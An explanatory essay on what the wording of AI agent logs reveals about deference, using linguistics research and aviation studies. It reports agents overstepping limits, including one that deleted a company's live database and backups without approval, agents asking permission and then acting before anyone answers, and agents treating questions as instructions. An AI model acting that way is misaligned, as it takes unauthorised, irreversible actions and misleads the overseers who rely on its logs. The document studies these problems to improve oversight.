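# What hedges, modal verbs and forms of request in AI agent logs show about deference

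## Agent logs, deference and what a change of wording might mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a code editor or a web browser, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or something stops it. As it works, it also writes plans, questions to the user, progress notes and a final summary. The record of a run is an agent log, and people who supervise agents read these logs partly to learn who is making the decisions. Suppose an agent's logs used to contain many instances of "may I?" and now mostly contain "I'll do it", or that "perhaps" and "I think" have become rare. The agent may now be leaving fewer decisions to people, but whether the new wording shows this depends on what the phrases mean in English and on whether the agent's actions match its words.

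### What an agent log contains

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, use the word "log" for any record produced by running an AI system. This includes the model's inputs (instructions and user messages), its outputs (replies, written reasoning and tool calls), whatever the environment sends back, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide much the same material by stage into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. They point out that the inputs tend to come from several places, including the task, the software around the model and the company that provides the model, so it can be hard to work out exactly what the agent was given. This is a problem for studying permission, because the sentence that granted it may be in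 a prompt that the log leaves out.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), who both work at the software vendor JFrog, propose signed logs in *Agentic process evidence* as a way of holding coding agents to account. In their small made-up example, a user asks an agent to limit how often other programs can call an ordering service. The agent's reasoning includes "Check the guidelines, then add a token bucket" (a token bucket is a standard device for capping the rate of requests). A tool call writes to a file, and the closing reply is "Added a token bucket on POST /api/orders." Neither quoted line contains a hedge, a modal verb or even an "I". Even a long log written this tersely would give someone studying its wording little to work with.

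The reasoning and the closing reply are both self-reports, meaning statements in the log about what the agent knows, intends, is allowed to do or has done. Self-reports usually appear in plans, requests to the user, written reasoning, progress notes and final summaries. A tool call is the action itself, or at least an attempt at it. Its result comes from the file system or the database and doesn't depend on how the agent describes it.

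When a step needs a person's approval, the request can contain text from both the model and the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. In the design described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the model writes the description of the step and the harness adds its own reason for asking above it. The same work describes a more serious problem: if the harness shuts down while a request is open, the process can answer "cancel" as it exits, which then looks like a refusal even though no person refused.

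Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and runtime data, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed its actions. Some tools reconstruct missing information afterwards. One of them, Watson, infers candidate reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs, so a "perhaps" in that reconstruction is Watson's word and not evidence of how the agent writes.

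### One migration, four log lines

Take a coding agent that maintains the software of an online shop. It has reached the point of running a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, and the database is live, with customers' orders in it. An engineer at the shop has the say over whether and when the script runs. The agent's log might contain any of these lines:

- "May I run the migration?"
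- "I could run the migration next."
- "I'll run the migration now."
- "I ran the migration."

From top to bottom, these lines seem to leave less and less to the engineer, but they reflect different moments of a job as much as different attitudes. With "May I", the agent asks permission. With "I could", it mentions an option and leaves it unclear whether anyone needs to reply. With "I'll", it announces a decision, and the engineer has perhaps a few seconds to object. By the time it writes "I ran", it is too late to object. Yet a single careful run could contain all of them, as the agent suggests the idea, asks, gets a yes, announces the start and reports the end. An agent that starts writing longer summaries will also produce more sentences like "I ran the migration", whoever made the decisions.

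In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was handling a routine task and deleted the database to fix a problem, without human approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* adds that the backups were also deleted, and that when the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for its reasons, its reply included "I ran a destructive action without being asked." Like "I ran the migration", this sentence is in the past tense and has no hedge or modal verb. It is also contrite, so a reader judging by tone would have thought the agent very humble, but the agent wrote it only after deleting the data.

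### Deference and autonomy

Deference means leaving a decision to the person entitled to make it and abiding by their decision. Autonomy is how much an agent does without a human decision, whether or not someone allowed it to.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy more narrowly, as how far the developers designed the agent to operate without its user. It sets out five levels based on the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, keeps this separation and concludes that tests of autonomy should measure how much user involvement an agent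 requests. An agent's logs already contain its requests, so counting them seems to provide that measure.

It would not measure deference, though. If the engineer has written, "Run all pending migrations tonight, don't check with me," an agent that runs them without asking acts with a good deal of autonomy, but it also defers, because it is following the engineer's decision. An agent that stopped to ask before each script would be more courteous but less autonomous and less deferential. A worse case is the reverse, where an agent writes "May I run the migration?" and starts the script two seconds later, before anyone has read the question. Its log contains a well-worded request for permission, although the engineer decided nothing.

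Even waiting for approval can be misleading as evidence of deference. Four of the five harnesses tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* hold an approval request open with no time limit. An agent in one of these harnesses waits because the harness will not carry out the step without approval, and the same model might not wait if it had a direct connection to the database.

Deference also depends on who is entitled to decide, which in turn depends on what the user asked for. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios about when agents should check with their users, puts the same calendar edit after two different instructions. One is "Move Project Sync to 3 PM", and the other is a request to review the calendar for conflicts and report what turns up. The user has already decided on the edit in the first case, but has asked only for information in the second. *Overeager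 Coding Agents* (2026) locates the risk in this gap between what the user asked for and what the agent does. Users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent can complete its task and still do damage through steps that look sensible but that nobody authorized. Making the agent more capable does not solve this problem, because the problem is a lack of authorization.

An agent's technical access to a system doesn't mean anyone has asked it to use that access. The shop's agent may have a password that lets it write to the live database even though no one has asked for a migration. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user asked for.

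Readers of logs also need to distinguish between kinds of question. Pochampally separates asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?") from asking for a missing fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user means. An agent that asks "Which database is the live one?" is missing a fact, and may run the migration without asking permission once it has the name. Across the ten models in that study, asking was also rarer when they had to act with tools than when they judged a proposed action, so deference in conversation may not predict deference at work.

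Wording and behaviour are harder to separate in a chat. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test of whether assistants leave important life decisions, such as quitting a job, to the user. The models did so consistently in early trials, so the designers had to add arguments for why the model should decide, for instance that the user was under stress. An assistant in that test only answers, so its text is its only behaviour, whereas an agent with a database connection can write one thing and do another.

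### Modality, mood and hedges

Modality, in linguistics, is the marking of possibility, necessity, permission or obligation. Epistemic wording concerns what is likely or known, as in "The migration may lock the orders table." Deontic wording concerns permission and obligation, as in "Only the engineer may approve the migration." The verb is the same in both, and "may" is no exception among English modal verbs:

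| Verb | Epistemic use in a log | Deontic use in a log |
|---|---|---|
| may | "The migration may take an hour." | "May I run the migration?" |
| should | "The script should finish by noon." | "We should take a backup first." |
| must | "Someone must have renamed this column." | "I must get approval before touching live data." |
| could | "The error could come from an old lock." | "You said I could change the test database." |

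Only the uses in the right-hand column bear directly on who decides. If the left-hand uses of "may" and "could" disappear from an agent's logs, the most likely reading is that the agent is writing with more certainty about the database. Some lines are ambiguous even to a careful reader. "I may run the migration tonight" can report a chance or a permission, and "The table should be empty" can express an expectation or set a condition. "Could" can also express plain ability, which is probably how most people first read "I could run the migration next". Whether that line is also an offer awaiting an answer depends on what the agent does after writing it.

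"I'll" contains the modal verb "will", so an agent that switches from "May I run the migration?" to "I'll run the migration now" still uses one modal verb. The modal changes from "may" to "will", and the sentence changes from a question to a statement.

Mood is the grammatical form of a sentence as a statement, question or command. An agent can use any of the three and still leave the decision with the engineer. "May I run the migration?" is a question, "Approve the migration when you're ready" is a command, and "I need your go-ahead for the migration" is a statement. In Kainan and Hershman's sample, the reasoning line about checking the guidelines is a command that the agent addresses to itself.

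A user's wording, too, may not show whether they want information or action. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one in the user's place. In one test, the simulated user asks only "how" and "why" questions, such as "how do we deploy this?" or "why is this slow?", and never asks for a change. A judge model then checks whether the agent did anything beyond reading. Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. Some of these cases are arguable, since a colleague who asks why a page is slow may well want it faster. But an agent that interprets a question as an instruction can proceed as if authorized, and its log will then read like that of an agent with permission.

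A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "I think" in "I think the migration finished." The request "May I run the migration?" makes no claim, so an agent could drop every hedge and still ask permission as before. Careful wording also doesn't settle who has the right to decide. In *Deontics*, Stevanovic (2023) explains that in human conversation the right a speaker displays (deontic stance) can differ from the right the speaker has (deontic status).

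### From a state to a conclusion

Wording is an appealing measure because logs are plentiful and, according to Kirgis and colleagues, analysing them costs far less than running additional evaluations. There is also often no one to question. Kainan and Hershman observe that when an agent's session ends, no colleague remains who could explain the change. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* often understood agents mainly through what they could see, and how closely they watched varied with time and fatigue. Many logs also lack any record of permissions, and in those the agent's phrasing may be the only evidence of who had the authority to decide.

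Keyword searches of logs are quick, but they can miss refusals. When a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges, Dubois and colleagues suspected that it was refusing some of the work. They wrote a short scanner that searched its messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and it found a few cases. Reading by hand then turned up clear refusals with none of the obvious keywords, and the phrasing varied especially between generations of models. This is especially a problem for anyone tracking a trend, because a search built on an older model's phrases could show a decline in refusals, or in requests for permission, when only the phrases had changed.

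The step from wording to deference is really a chain of four links, and the conclusion needs every one of them:

1. **State.** Something about the agent, or about the permissions people have given it, affects how often it leaves decisions to them. This link breaks when only the permissions have changed, since an agent with orders not to ask will ask less however ready it is to defer.
2. **Wording.** That state affects what the agent writes. The link breaks when a new model version, a new system prompt or training for a different style changes the text and leaves the state as it was.
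3. **Count.** Someone turns the text into a rate of hedges, modal verbs or requests. The link breaks when the search lumps "may fail" together with "may I", or passes over "OK to go ahead?" because it contains neither.
4. **Conclusion.** From a change in the rate, a reader infers a change in behaviour. The link breaks when the agent's actions do not follow its words, as when it asks about the migration and runs the script before the engineer can answer.

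## How English marks who has the right to decide

Most English speakers would agree that "May I run the migration?" leaves more of the decision to the engineer than "I'll run the migration now". Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk turn by turn, have tried to work out what creates that impression and how reliable it is. They study people, and some of the most relevant recordings are in Finnish, but readers of agent logs face the same question of whether a speaker's wording shows who has the right to decide.

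### Stance

In linguistics, a stance is a position that a speaker takes in a way other people can see or hear. Stevanovic's dissertation on authority at work, *Deontic Rights in Interaction* (2013), takes this definition from the linguist John Du Bois. By this definition, a private doubt becomes a stance only when the speaker shows it, in words or with a gesture.

Speakers' wording shows how much they claim to know. *Participants' Deontic Rights and Action Formation* (Stevanovic, 2011) borrows three examples from the sociologist John Heritage: "Are you married?", "You're married, aren't you?" and "You're married." The speaker claims more knowledge each time. Speakers can similarly claim or disclaim the right to decide, which is called taking a deontic stance. Stevanovic imagines someone who wants their spouse to stop humming during the weather report on the radio. By saying "Shut up!", the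 speaker bluntly claims the right to silence. "Would you please be quiet?" leaves the choice to the spouse. The speaker claims least with "I'm sorry. I can't hear the radio weather report", since the spouse has to work out that the speaker wants something.

The two kinds of stance differ in what the philosopher of language Searle called direction of fit. A speaker who claims knowledge tries to describe the world as it is, while a speaker who claims a decision tries to change the world to match the words. If an agent writes "The orders table has two million rows" and the count is wrong, the agent has made a mistake. If it writes "I'll run the migration now", the sentence becomes true only when the agent runs the script.

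Agents mostly write about their own next steps, and the dissertation has examples of this too. A graduate student who tells a supervisor "I'll submit my dissertation now" treats the decision as made. A student who asks "Do you think that I could submit my dissertation now?" makes the decision depend on the supervisor, and one who asks "When do you think that I could submit my dissertation?" waits for the supervisor to come up with a plan. The agent's version of the last question is "When should I run the migration?" Here the agent hands over the timing completely without using "may", but takes for granted that the migration will happen.

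"I'll submit my dissertation now" sounds bold to a supervisor because students don't usually decide that alone. The student's mother would probably hear the same sentence as just news, so the boldness doesn't come from the grammar.

### Announcing, proposing and deciding

*Deontic Authority in Interaction* (Stevanovic and Peräkylä, 2012) examines how people claim such rights in real meetings and how their colleagues respond. It uses video recordings of pastors and cantors (church musicians) planning their joint work in Finland's Evangelical Lutheran Church. Stevanovic's dissertation describes the full set as 15 meetings from seven congregations, about ten hours in all. Stevanovic, who had worked as a cantor, chose this setting because rank there has become unclear. Pastors often used to pick the hymns alone but now increasingly pick them with the cantor, and it isn't obvious whether an ordinary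 parish pastor outranks a cantor. So rights that people elsewhere take for granted tend to come up in the conversation.

A speaker who proposes something describes a future event and makes it depend on the other person's approval, as a cantor does with "the benediction could be sung". When announcing something, the speaker states as fact that it will happen.

Stevanovic (2012), in *Establishing joint decisions in a dyad*, traced the outcomes of 297 proposals from the same meetings. A proposal became a joint decision when the recipient showed that they knew what it was about (access), agreed with it (agreement), and committed to acting on it (commitment). In one case, a pastor suggests hymn 33. The cantor finds the page, says she had been looking at the same one, and then says "let's take it". Both write it down. If the recipient stops partway, the proposal usually lapses without anyone rejecting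 it. If the recipient commits without showing access or agreement, the result is a unilateral decision by the proposer.

Many approvals of an agent's work would fail this standard. An engineer who types "ok" without opening the migration script has shown commitment but no access. By Stevanovic's account, the agent has then made the decision alone, even if it asked "May I?" and waited for the answer.

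In the Finnish meetings, a recipient might answer an announcement with *selvä* ("alright") or *aha* ("I see"). A recipient who says *selvä* accepts that the announcement has consequences for them and that the first speaker was entitled to settle the matter, while one who says *aha* treats it as information without granting that right. Stevanovic and Peräkylä call a reply congruent when it accepts the division of rights that the first speaker assumed, and incongruent when it resists that division. They concentrated on cases where the second speaker had no objection to the plan, so any resistance was about who had the right to make it. Even praise can be incongruent, because a colleague who answers an announced decision with "that's good" implies that their judgement of it counts.

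In an example from the 2011 paper, a priest in charge of next Sunday's mass tells the priest assisting her that he will prepare the intercession, a prayer in the service. He is also the vicar, and therefore her superior in the parish. He hesitates and asks which of them is doing it, and she answers "you". He says okay, but then remarks that the parish usually gives this task to the priest in charge. He replies "that's fine" and drops the subject only after she says "I would wish for that". It seems he was willing to prepare the prayer but thought she should have asked him to, rather than announcing that he would.

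An engineer's reply can show whether they accept the agent's right to decide, so counting only the agent's phrases would miss this evidence. If the agent writes "I'll run the migration now" and the engineer answers "alright", the two agree about whose decision it was. If the engineer answers "fine, but ask me first next time", the migration still goes ahead, but the engineer has disputed the agent's right to announce it without asking.

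### Entitlement and contingency

Curl and Drew (2008), in *Contingency and Action*, compared requests in English telephone calls between family and friends with requests in calls to a doctor outside office hours. Callers to family and friends mostly used modal verbs, as in "Can you" or "Could you", while callers to the doctor most often began with "I wonder if". This phrase was always in the present tense in the recordings, so a search for "I was wondering if", which textbook discussions of polite requests tend to cite, would have found nothing.

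After looking at more recordings, Curl and Drew concluded that the choice between "Can you" and "I wonder if" depends more on contingency than on the setting. Contingency is whatever might prevent the other person from granting the request, as far as the speaker knows or expects. Entitlement, the speaker's right to expect a yes, goes with it. Callers who say "Can you" treat the request as one they are entitled to make and expect few obstacles, while those who say "I wonder if" show that they don't know whether the doctor is free to come or whether their problem justifies a visit. Curl and Drew had first thought that people were just more formal with doctors, and calls from private homes to service organizations seemed to support this, since those callers also said "I wonder if".

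Drew later placed the forms on a scale in a talk at the University of York, which a teaching blog reported in *I wonder if we can talk about requests* (2015). The scale starts with imperatives, which show high entitlement and low contingency, and moves through "I need you to", then "could" and "can", to "I wonder if". For example, a lecturer can tell a student "Pass me that pen" when the pen is unused on the desk, while a man with back pain asks the doctor "I wonder if you'd come out".

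The scale measures how speakers present a request, which may have little to do with how serious the matter is. Curl and Drew report that some callers did not treat apparently grave problems as grave, including one calling about an 83-year-old who had been unable to keep down food or drink for more than three days. The most tentative requests in an agent's log may likewise not be about the most dangerous steps.

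Contingency can also explain a change in wording. Suppose an agent used to write "I wonder if you could approve the migration" and now writes "Can you approve the migration?" It may be claiming more of a right to the approval, or it may have less reason to expect an obstacle because the engineer mentioned being at their desk all afternoon. According to Stevanovic (2023), in *Deontic authority*, requests that show more entitlement generally show less contingency, but someone with very high authority may expect compliance however much trouble it causes.

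Recordings of real calls can't show that entitlement causes people to choose one form of request over another, because callers to doctors differ from callers to friends in many ways at once. *Does entitlement shape which "formats" requesters and recipients prefer?* (Trott, 2020) describes three online experiments that Sean Trott and Federico Rossano ran to test for this effect. Participants read short scenes in which a character needs something, such as help carrying a heavy desk. Each scene had a high-entitlement and a low-entitlement version, which differed in the characters' relationship, the urgency of the request, or whether one character owed the other a favour.

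In the first experiment, participants typed the request in their own words. Direct requests ("Give me a ride to the airport") made up 32% of answers when entitlement was high and 25% when it was low, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, participants chose from four ready-made forms, and the effect was clear. Direct requests fell from 33% with high entitlement to 13% with low, while forms like "I was wondering if you could" rose from 25% to 41%.

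So people know which form suits which level of entitlement, but may not act on that knowledge when they write freely. Trott speculates that people composing from scratch fall back on a few default forms, mostly "Can you", and that a larger study might still find an effect. The first experiment most resembles a log, since people writing to an agent also compose their own requests instead of choosing from four phrases. If entitlement makes so little difference to what people type, a single typed request is weak evidence of how entitled its writer was.

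In the third experiment, participants rated how appropriate requests were. Direct requests averaged 3.26 when the character had low entitlement and 4.23 when entitlement was high. Only the "I wonder if you could" type had ratings that did not depend on entitlement, so a writer who always uses it will rarely sound presumptuous, but a reader can't tell from it what rights the writer has. Trott thinks these results are compatible with politeness theory, which explains indirect requests through power, social distance and the size of the favour. He also accepts that invented scenes are a poor substitute for real ones, and notes that some participants did not adjust their preferences to entitlement at all.

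All of these are requests for somebody else to act. The first of the four log lines, "May I run the migration?", is a request for permission for the agent itself to act, so the findings apply less directly to it than to "Could you approve the migration?"

### Why people with authority can speak softly

Deontic status is a speaker's right to decide, however they word what they say, and it always covers a particular area. Stevanovic uses the example of a professor who may choose the questions for an exam but has no say in whether a student walks, cycles or takes the bus to it.

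Listeners use a speaker's status to work out what the speaker is doing. When a doctor tells a hospital nurse "I'll need a 19 gauge needle", the sentence works as an instruction although it only describes the doctor. A four-year-old who says "I need a spoon" at a meal is also giving a kind of instruction, because parents are obliged to feed their children. In one of the church meetings, a pastor remarks that she needs a hymnal too. The cantor does nothing, and the pastor keeps talking and doesn't seem to have expected a response. The three sentences have nearly the same grammar but differ in what the listener owes the speaker.

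People with secure authority can therefore leave most of it unstated. A manager's "Could you look at this today?" may be an order, and the employee will probably take it as one. People with less authority can't count on that, and Stevanovic observes that they sometimes try to inflate their authority with more assertive commands. A speaker's wording may therefore be more assertive or more tentative than their right to decide would suggest.

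Stance and status still often agree. Stevanovic reports Heritage's suggestion that speakers may generally prefer to match the two, which would help keep hierarchies in place. If that is right, wording carries some information about rank on average. It is least reliable when speakers are very sure of their authority or are trying to gain more. A supervisor of agents would particularly want to detect attempts to gain authority.

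Conversation analysts disagree about whether a researcher may use status as evidence. On the stricter view, which Stevanovic associates with Emanuel Schegloff, analysts should consider rank only where the participants visibly treat it as relevant, because an analyst who expects to find power can find it in any conversation. Stevanovic shares this worry but replies that participants themselves take some power relations for granted and use them to understand each other. There is a practical reason to side with her when studying agent logs, since a reader who ignores the permissions people gave an agent cannot tell whether "I'll" was presumptuous or obedient.

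### The database lines again

The table below gives the stance of each of the four lines. It also shows what each line amounts to when the engineer has told the agent to get approval before touching the live database, and when the engineer has already told it to go ahead.

| Line | Stance on running the script | Engineer has kept the decision | Engineer has already approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May I run the migration?" | Leaves it to the engineer | Stance matches status | Agent claims less than it has |
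| "I could run the migration next." | Proposes it, or only mentions it | Proposal that needs an answer | Suggestion about the order of work |
| "I'll run the migration now." | Treats it as settled | Agent claims a right it lacks | Agent carries out the engineer's decision |
| "I ran the migration." | None, since the action is over | Report of an overstep | Report of a finished task |

The meaning of "I'll run the migration now" changes most between the last two columns, from overstepping to obedience, though the words stay the same. Similarly, the student's "I'll submit my dissertation now" is bold when said to a supervisor and ordinary when said to a mother. An agent's status can change more quickly, however. A pastor's standing in a parish builds up over years, but an agent can gain or lose the right to run a script when someone edits one line in a configuration file.

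The second line, "I could run the migration next", is the hardest to classify, and the church recordings suggest why. "The benediction could be sung" is not a question and doesn't contain "I", yet it counts as a proposal in those meetings because the two people are there to make such choices. The migration line might also count as a proposal in a live chat with the engineer, but in a progress note that nobody will read until morning, it can hardly invite anyone to decide anything tonight.

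"I ran the migration" does not fit the scheme well, because Stevanovic defines deontic stance for talk that is in some way about future actions. An agent that writes this line is claiming to know what has already happened.

Statements about the speaker's own plans can also put obligations on the listener. In one meeting, a cantor needs to know whether a group of war veterans will sing at a service. She tells the pastor that she can't be reached on Friday and will be away from Saturday, and the pastor responds by offering to phone the veterans. Similarly, "I'll run the migration at noon" could oblige the engineer to arrange for the shop to be offline by then, if the migration requires it.

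### What the forms leave open

A sentence's place on the scale from imperatives to "I wonder if" does not by itself show whether it claims authority. According to Stevanovic's 2023 entry on deontic authority, an imperative or a verb such as "must", "should" or "may" is not enough to make a sentence a claim of authority, and the analyst also has to look at how the participants treat it. A colleague who says "you must see a doctor" is giving friendly advice, and any authority involved comes from knowing something about health. People also use imperatives to make offers and to explain how to do things. Similarly, an agent that writes "You must restart the server before the new index works" is explaining how the server works.

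A speaker can also hide who made a decision without using a modal verb. In one meeting, a pastor tells a cantor that an evening service "has been delegated" to the deacons. He presumably delegated it himself, but the passive leaves him out. The cantor now has to make arrangements with the deacons, and he starts to explain this when she answers absent-mindedly. An agent that writes "The migration has been scheduled for tonight" uses the same construction. The sentence has no hedge, request or "I'll", and a reader would have to check the tool calls to find out whether the agent or the engineer scheduled it.

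Some of the evidence in the recordings also has no equivalent in text. In the dissertation, the effect of the same approving words depended on how people said them. Approval in a lively voice settled the decision, while approval in a flat voice left it unsettled until there had been more talk. An engineer's typed "yeah, that's good" could be either. The translation from Finnish is a further problem. Stevanovic cautions that English and Finnish speakers may show compliance differently, and cites research in which doctors pressed patients for an "okay" after recommending a treatment, a pattern that did not appear in comparable Finnish consultations. The contrast between "alright" and "I see" may therefore be less clear in English.

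Hedges can affect who decides as well as how certain a speaker sounds. The Finnish pastors and cantors often presented a plan as a thought, beginning with "I was thinking that". When a speaker stated a conditional plan without this phrase, colleagues regularly took it as information about something in which they had no say. With the phrase, the plan was still open to change, and colleagues could join in deciding or let the idea pass without refusing it. If an agent stops writing "I was thinking of running the migration tonight" and writes "The migration would run tonight", it has dropped a hedge and may also have stopped giving others a say in the plan.

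A speaker can express doubt and still keep some control. Stevanovic (2015), in *Displays of uncertainty and proximal deontic claims*, separates two rights that a proposal involves: the distal claim, to a say in some future action, such as which hymn the congregation will sing, and the proximal claim, to a say in the conversation itself, including what the two people should be deciding now. Among about 300 proposals, Stevanovic collected 35 cases in which the speaker got no real response and then began to question their own idea. These speakers soften the distal claim but keep the proximal one, because by voicing doubt they present the subject as a problem and ask the other person to deal with it.

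Recipients responded in three ways. In one case, a pastor suggests a sermon hymn and then asks whether that would be too much. Her colleague thinks for several seconds and suggests a hymn at a slightly different point in the service, which treats her question as worth raising even though her own idea goes no further. In another, a pastor admits that the hymn she has proposed is short, and the cantor replies only "it is short". She defends the hymn without success and is more passive afterwards. In the third, a pastor proposes a place for the choir's song and asks whether the cantor has something else planned there. The cantor says no, which removes the doubt, but he doesn't say whether he likes the idea, so the pastor has to propose it again.

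Stevanovic selected 35 proposals that all failed and left out the rare ones that survived a display of doubt, so the collection can't show how often doubt helps a speaker get a plan accepted. It does show that a speaker can sound unsure and still determine what the other person has to think about. An agent that writes "I could drop the old index first, or would that slow down the checkout?" has hedged, asked a question and left the decision open, but the engineer now has to think about the old index. In *Deontic rights*, Stevanovic (2023) concludes that people seldom divide rights fully equally, since even a speaker who makes a plan depend on approval requires the other person to take part in deciding. An agent that sent forty such questions in an evening would leave every decision to the engineer but largely control how the engineer spent the evening.

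The pastors and cantors began to doubt their proposals while watching a colleague look down and say nothing. An agent writing in a log often has nobody to watch, so its use of the same words may have another cause, such as a habit from its training data.

A speaker can explicitly hand over a decision while still trying to influence it. Landmark and colleagues (2015) described medical consultations about potentially invasive treatment in which doctor and patient each gave up the right to decide and tried to give it to the other. Toerien (2026), in *It's your choice to make*, found the same practice in British neurology consultations and calls it deontic inversion. Clinicians used it to pursue an option they had recommended, to make room for a choice that might look less than ideal, or to mark a decision as not medical. Toerien thinks people do this when a decision has more than one defensible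 basis, rather than to fight over who gets to decide. She expects to find it well outside medicine.

An engineer and an agent could have technical reasons to migrate a database tonight and commercial reasons to wait. If the agent writes "It's your decision whether we migrate tonight", it could be about to argue again for tonight, or it could be accepting the engineer's preference for a slower plan. It could also be acknowledging that whether to close the shop for an hour is a business question, which it can't answer by inspecting the database. The engineer would have to read on, and perhaps say no, to find out which the agent meant.

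## What wording reveals about rank among people

Conversation analysts mostly study one exchange at a time, but other researchers have counted the wordings used by airline pilots and Wikipedia editors, whose ranks are on record. They found that people with more power tend to make blunter requests. Some of the differences are small, though, and danger, experience and local custom also affect how bluntly people speak and write.

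### Politeness and power

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's book *Politeness* (1987) starts from the idea of face, the public image that a person wants others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free to act. A request threatens negative face because the recipient has to comply, refuse or at least reply. Speakers can soften the threat by apologising, hedging or asking indirectly ("Would you mind").

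In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) write that politeness theory predicts that the more power speakers have relative to the listener, the less polite their requests will be. Showing respect takes some effort, if only extra words, and powerful people can get what they want without it. They may also remind the listener of their power by leaving it out.

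Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024), in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, stress that the threat to face comes from what a speaker is trying to do, while politeness depends on how they do it. They compare two questions from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One editor asks a colleague whether there is "any reason why this category is named differently", and another demands to know why someone requested a second review three days after the first one failed. Both questions oblige the reader to answer, but the second is also a reproach. An agent's questions "May I run the migration?" and "Why haven't you approved the migration?" differ in the same way, so simply counting questions would mix deference with complaint.

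### Requests in the cockpit

Every airline crew has a captain with final authority and at least one subordinate, so cockpits are a good place to test the prediction. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, studied the cockpit transcripts of eight accidents for NASA. They divided the talk into 1,725 speech acts, which are utterances classed by what they do, such as requesting or reporting. They then scored the speech acts for mitigation, meaning how indirect or tentative the wording is. Their scale has four levels:

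- aggravated: "Listen, close that damn window right now."
- direct: "Close the window."
- low mitigation: "Would you close the window?"
- high mitigation: "Please, would you mind closing the window?"

To check the scale, the researchers trained six airline professionals in the categories and had them score 31 utterances. The professionals agreed with the researchers 80.1% of the time, just above the required 80%.

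The researchers formed their hypotheses on two of the transcripts, tested them on the other six, and pooled all eight. They left out checklists and talk unrelated to flying the aircraft. They used a one-sided t-test to compare average scores for hypotheses about mitigation, and a chi-squared test to compare frequencies for those about planning. The table gives the p-values. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

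| Hypothesis | Test | Six test transcripts | Two formulation transcripts | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requests to superiors are more mitigated | t | 0.009 | 0.32 | 0.022 |
| 2. Requests are less mitigated in an emergency the crew recognises | t | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.0003 |
| 3. Requests are less mitigated in a problem the crew recognises | t | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.047 |
| 4. Captains and subordinates differ in how much they plan and explain | chi-squared | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.086 |
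| 5. Planning and explanation are rarer in recognised emergencies | chi-squared | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 6. Planning and explanation are more common in recognised problems | chi-squared | below 0.000001 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| 7. New topics that nobody takes up are more mitigated | t | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.0064 |
| 8. Proposals that the captain does not adopt are more mitigated | t | 0.002 | about 0.2 | 0.008 |

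Two of the p-values in Goguen and colleagues' paper look like mistakes. For the pooled emergency result, they give 0.003 in the text but 0.0003 in the summary, and the t value of 3.46 fits 0.0003. For topics that nobody took up in the six test transcripts, they give 0.01, but the t value of 1.65 corresponds to about 0.05.

Subordinates softened their requests more than captains, as politeness theory predicts. But this difference did not appear in the two formulation transcripts alone, perhaps because they contain too few requests, and a second test on the pooled data just missed the usual threshold of 0.05. There is stronger evidence that requests became more direct in emergencies, which the researchers define as starting when the whole crew begins attending to the situation that led to the accident. They suggest that people in danger think more about the situation and less about their relationship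 with the listener.

The effect of rank was also small. If both ranks made similar numbers of requests, a t value of 2.01 on 254 requests means a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Someone who took one request from each rank at random and guessed that the softer one came from the subordinate would be right about 57% of the time.

Even that may be optimistic, because all these speech acts came from only 25 people, and one person's utterances tend to resemble each other. Goguen and colleagues checked that the most talkative speakers of each rank were not unusual. They also warn that accident transcripts are poorly suited to studying individuals, since each crew faced a different situation. They add that mitigation describes language and does not directly reveal a speaker's state of mind.

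The last two hypotheses might mean that captains ignore proposals because they are softened. But speakers may also soften the proposals they are least sure of, and captains may be right to drop some of those. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the transcripts alone.

### "I'll call ATC"

One of the eight accidents was the Air Florida crash of January 1982, in which an aircraft with ice on its wings and a false engine reading hit the Potomac River in Washington. A paper included in Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication*, a report to NASA on work done in 1996 and 1997, quotes the first officer. He remarked several times on the ice while waiting to take off. During the takeoff run he said that the engine readings were not right. When the captain disagreed, he briefly repeated his objection and then said "Ah, maybe it is." The words express doubt, but he may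 have been deferring to the captain.

Captains and first officers often have different things to say in a real cockpit, so Fischer gave both ranks the same eight written incidents with the roles reversed. In one, the weather radar shows heavy rain 25 miles ahead, and the pilot who is flying keeps straight on. Participants wrote exactly what they would say to correct the other pilot. Fischer analysed the answers of 63 captains and 81 first officers from three US airlines.

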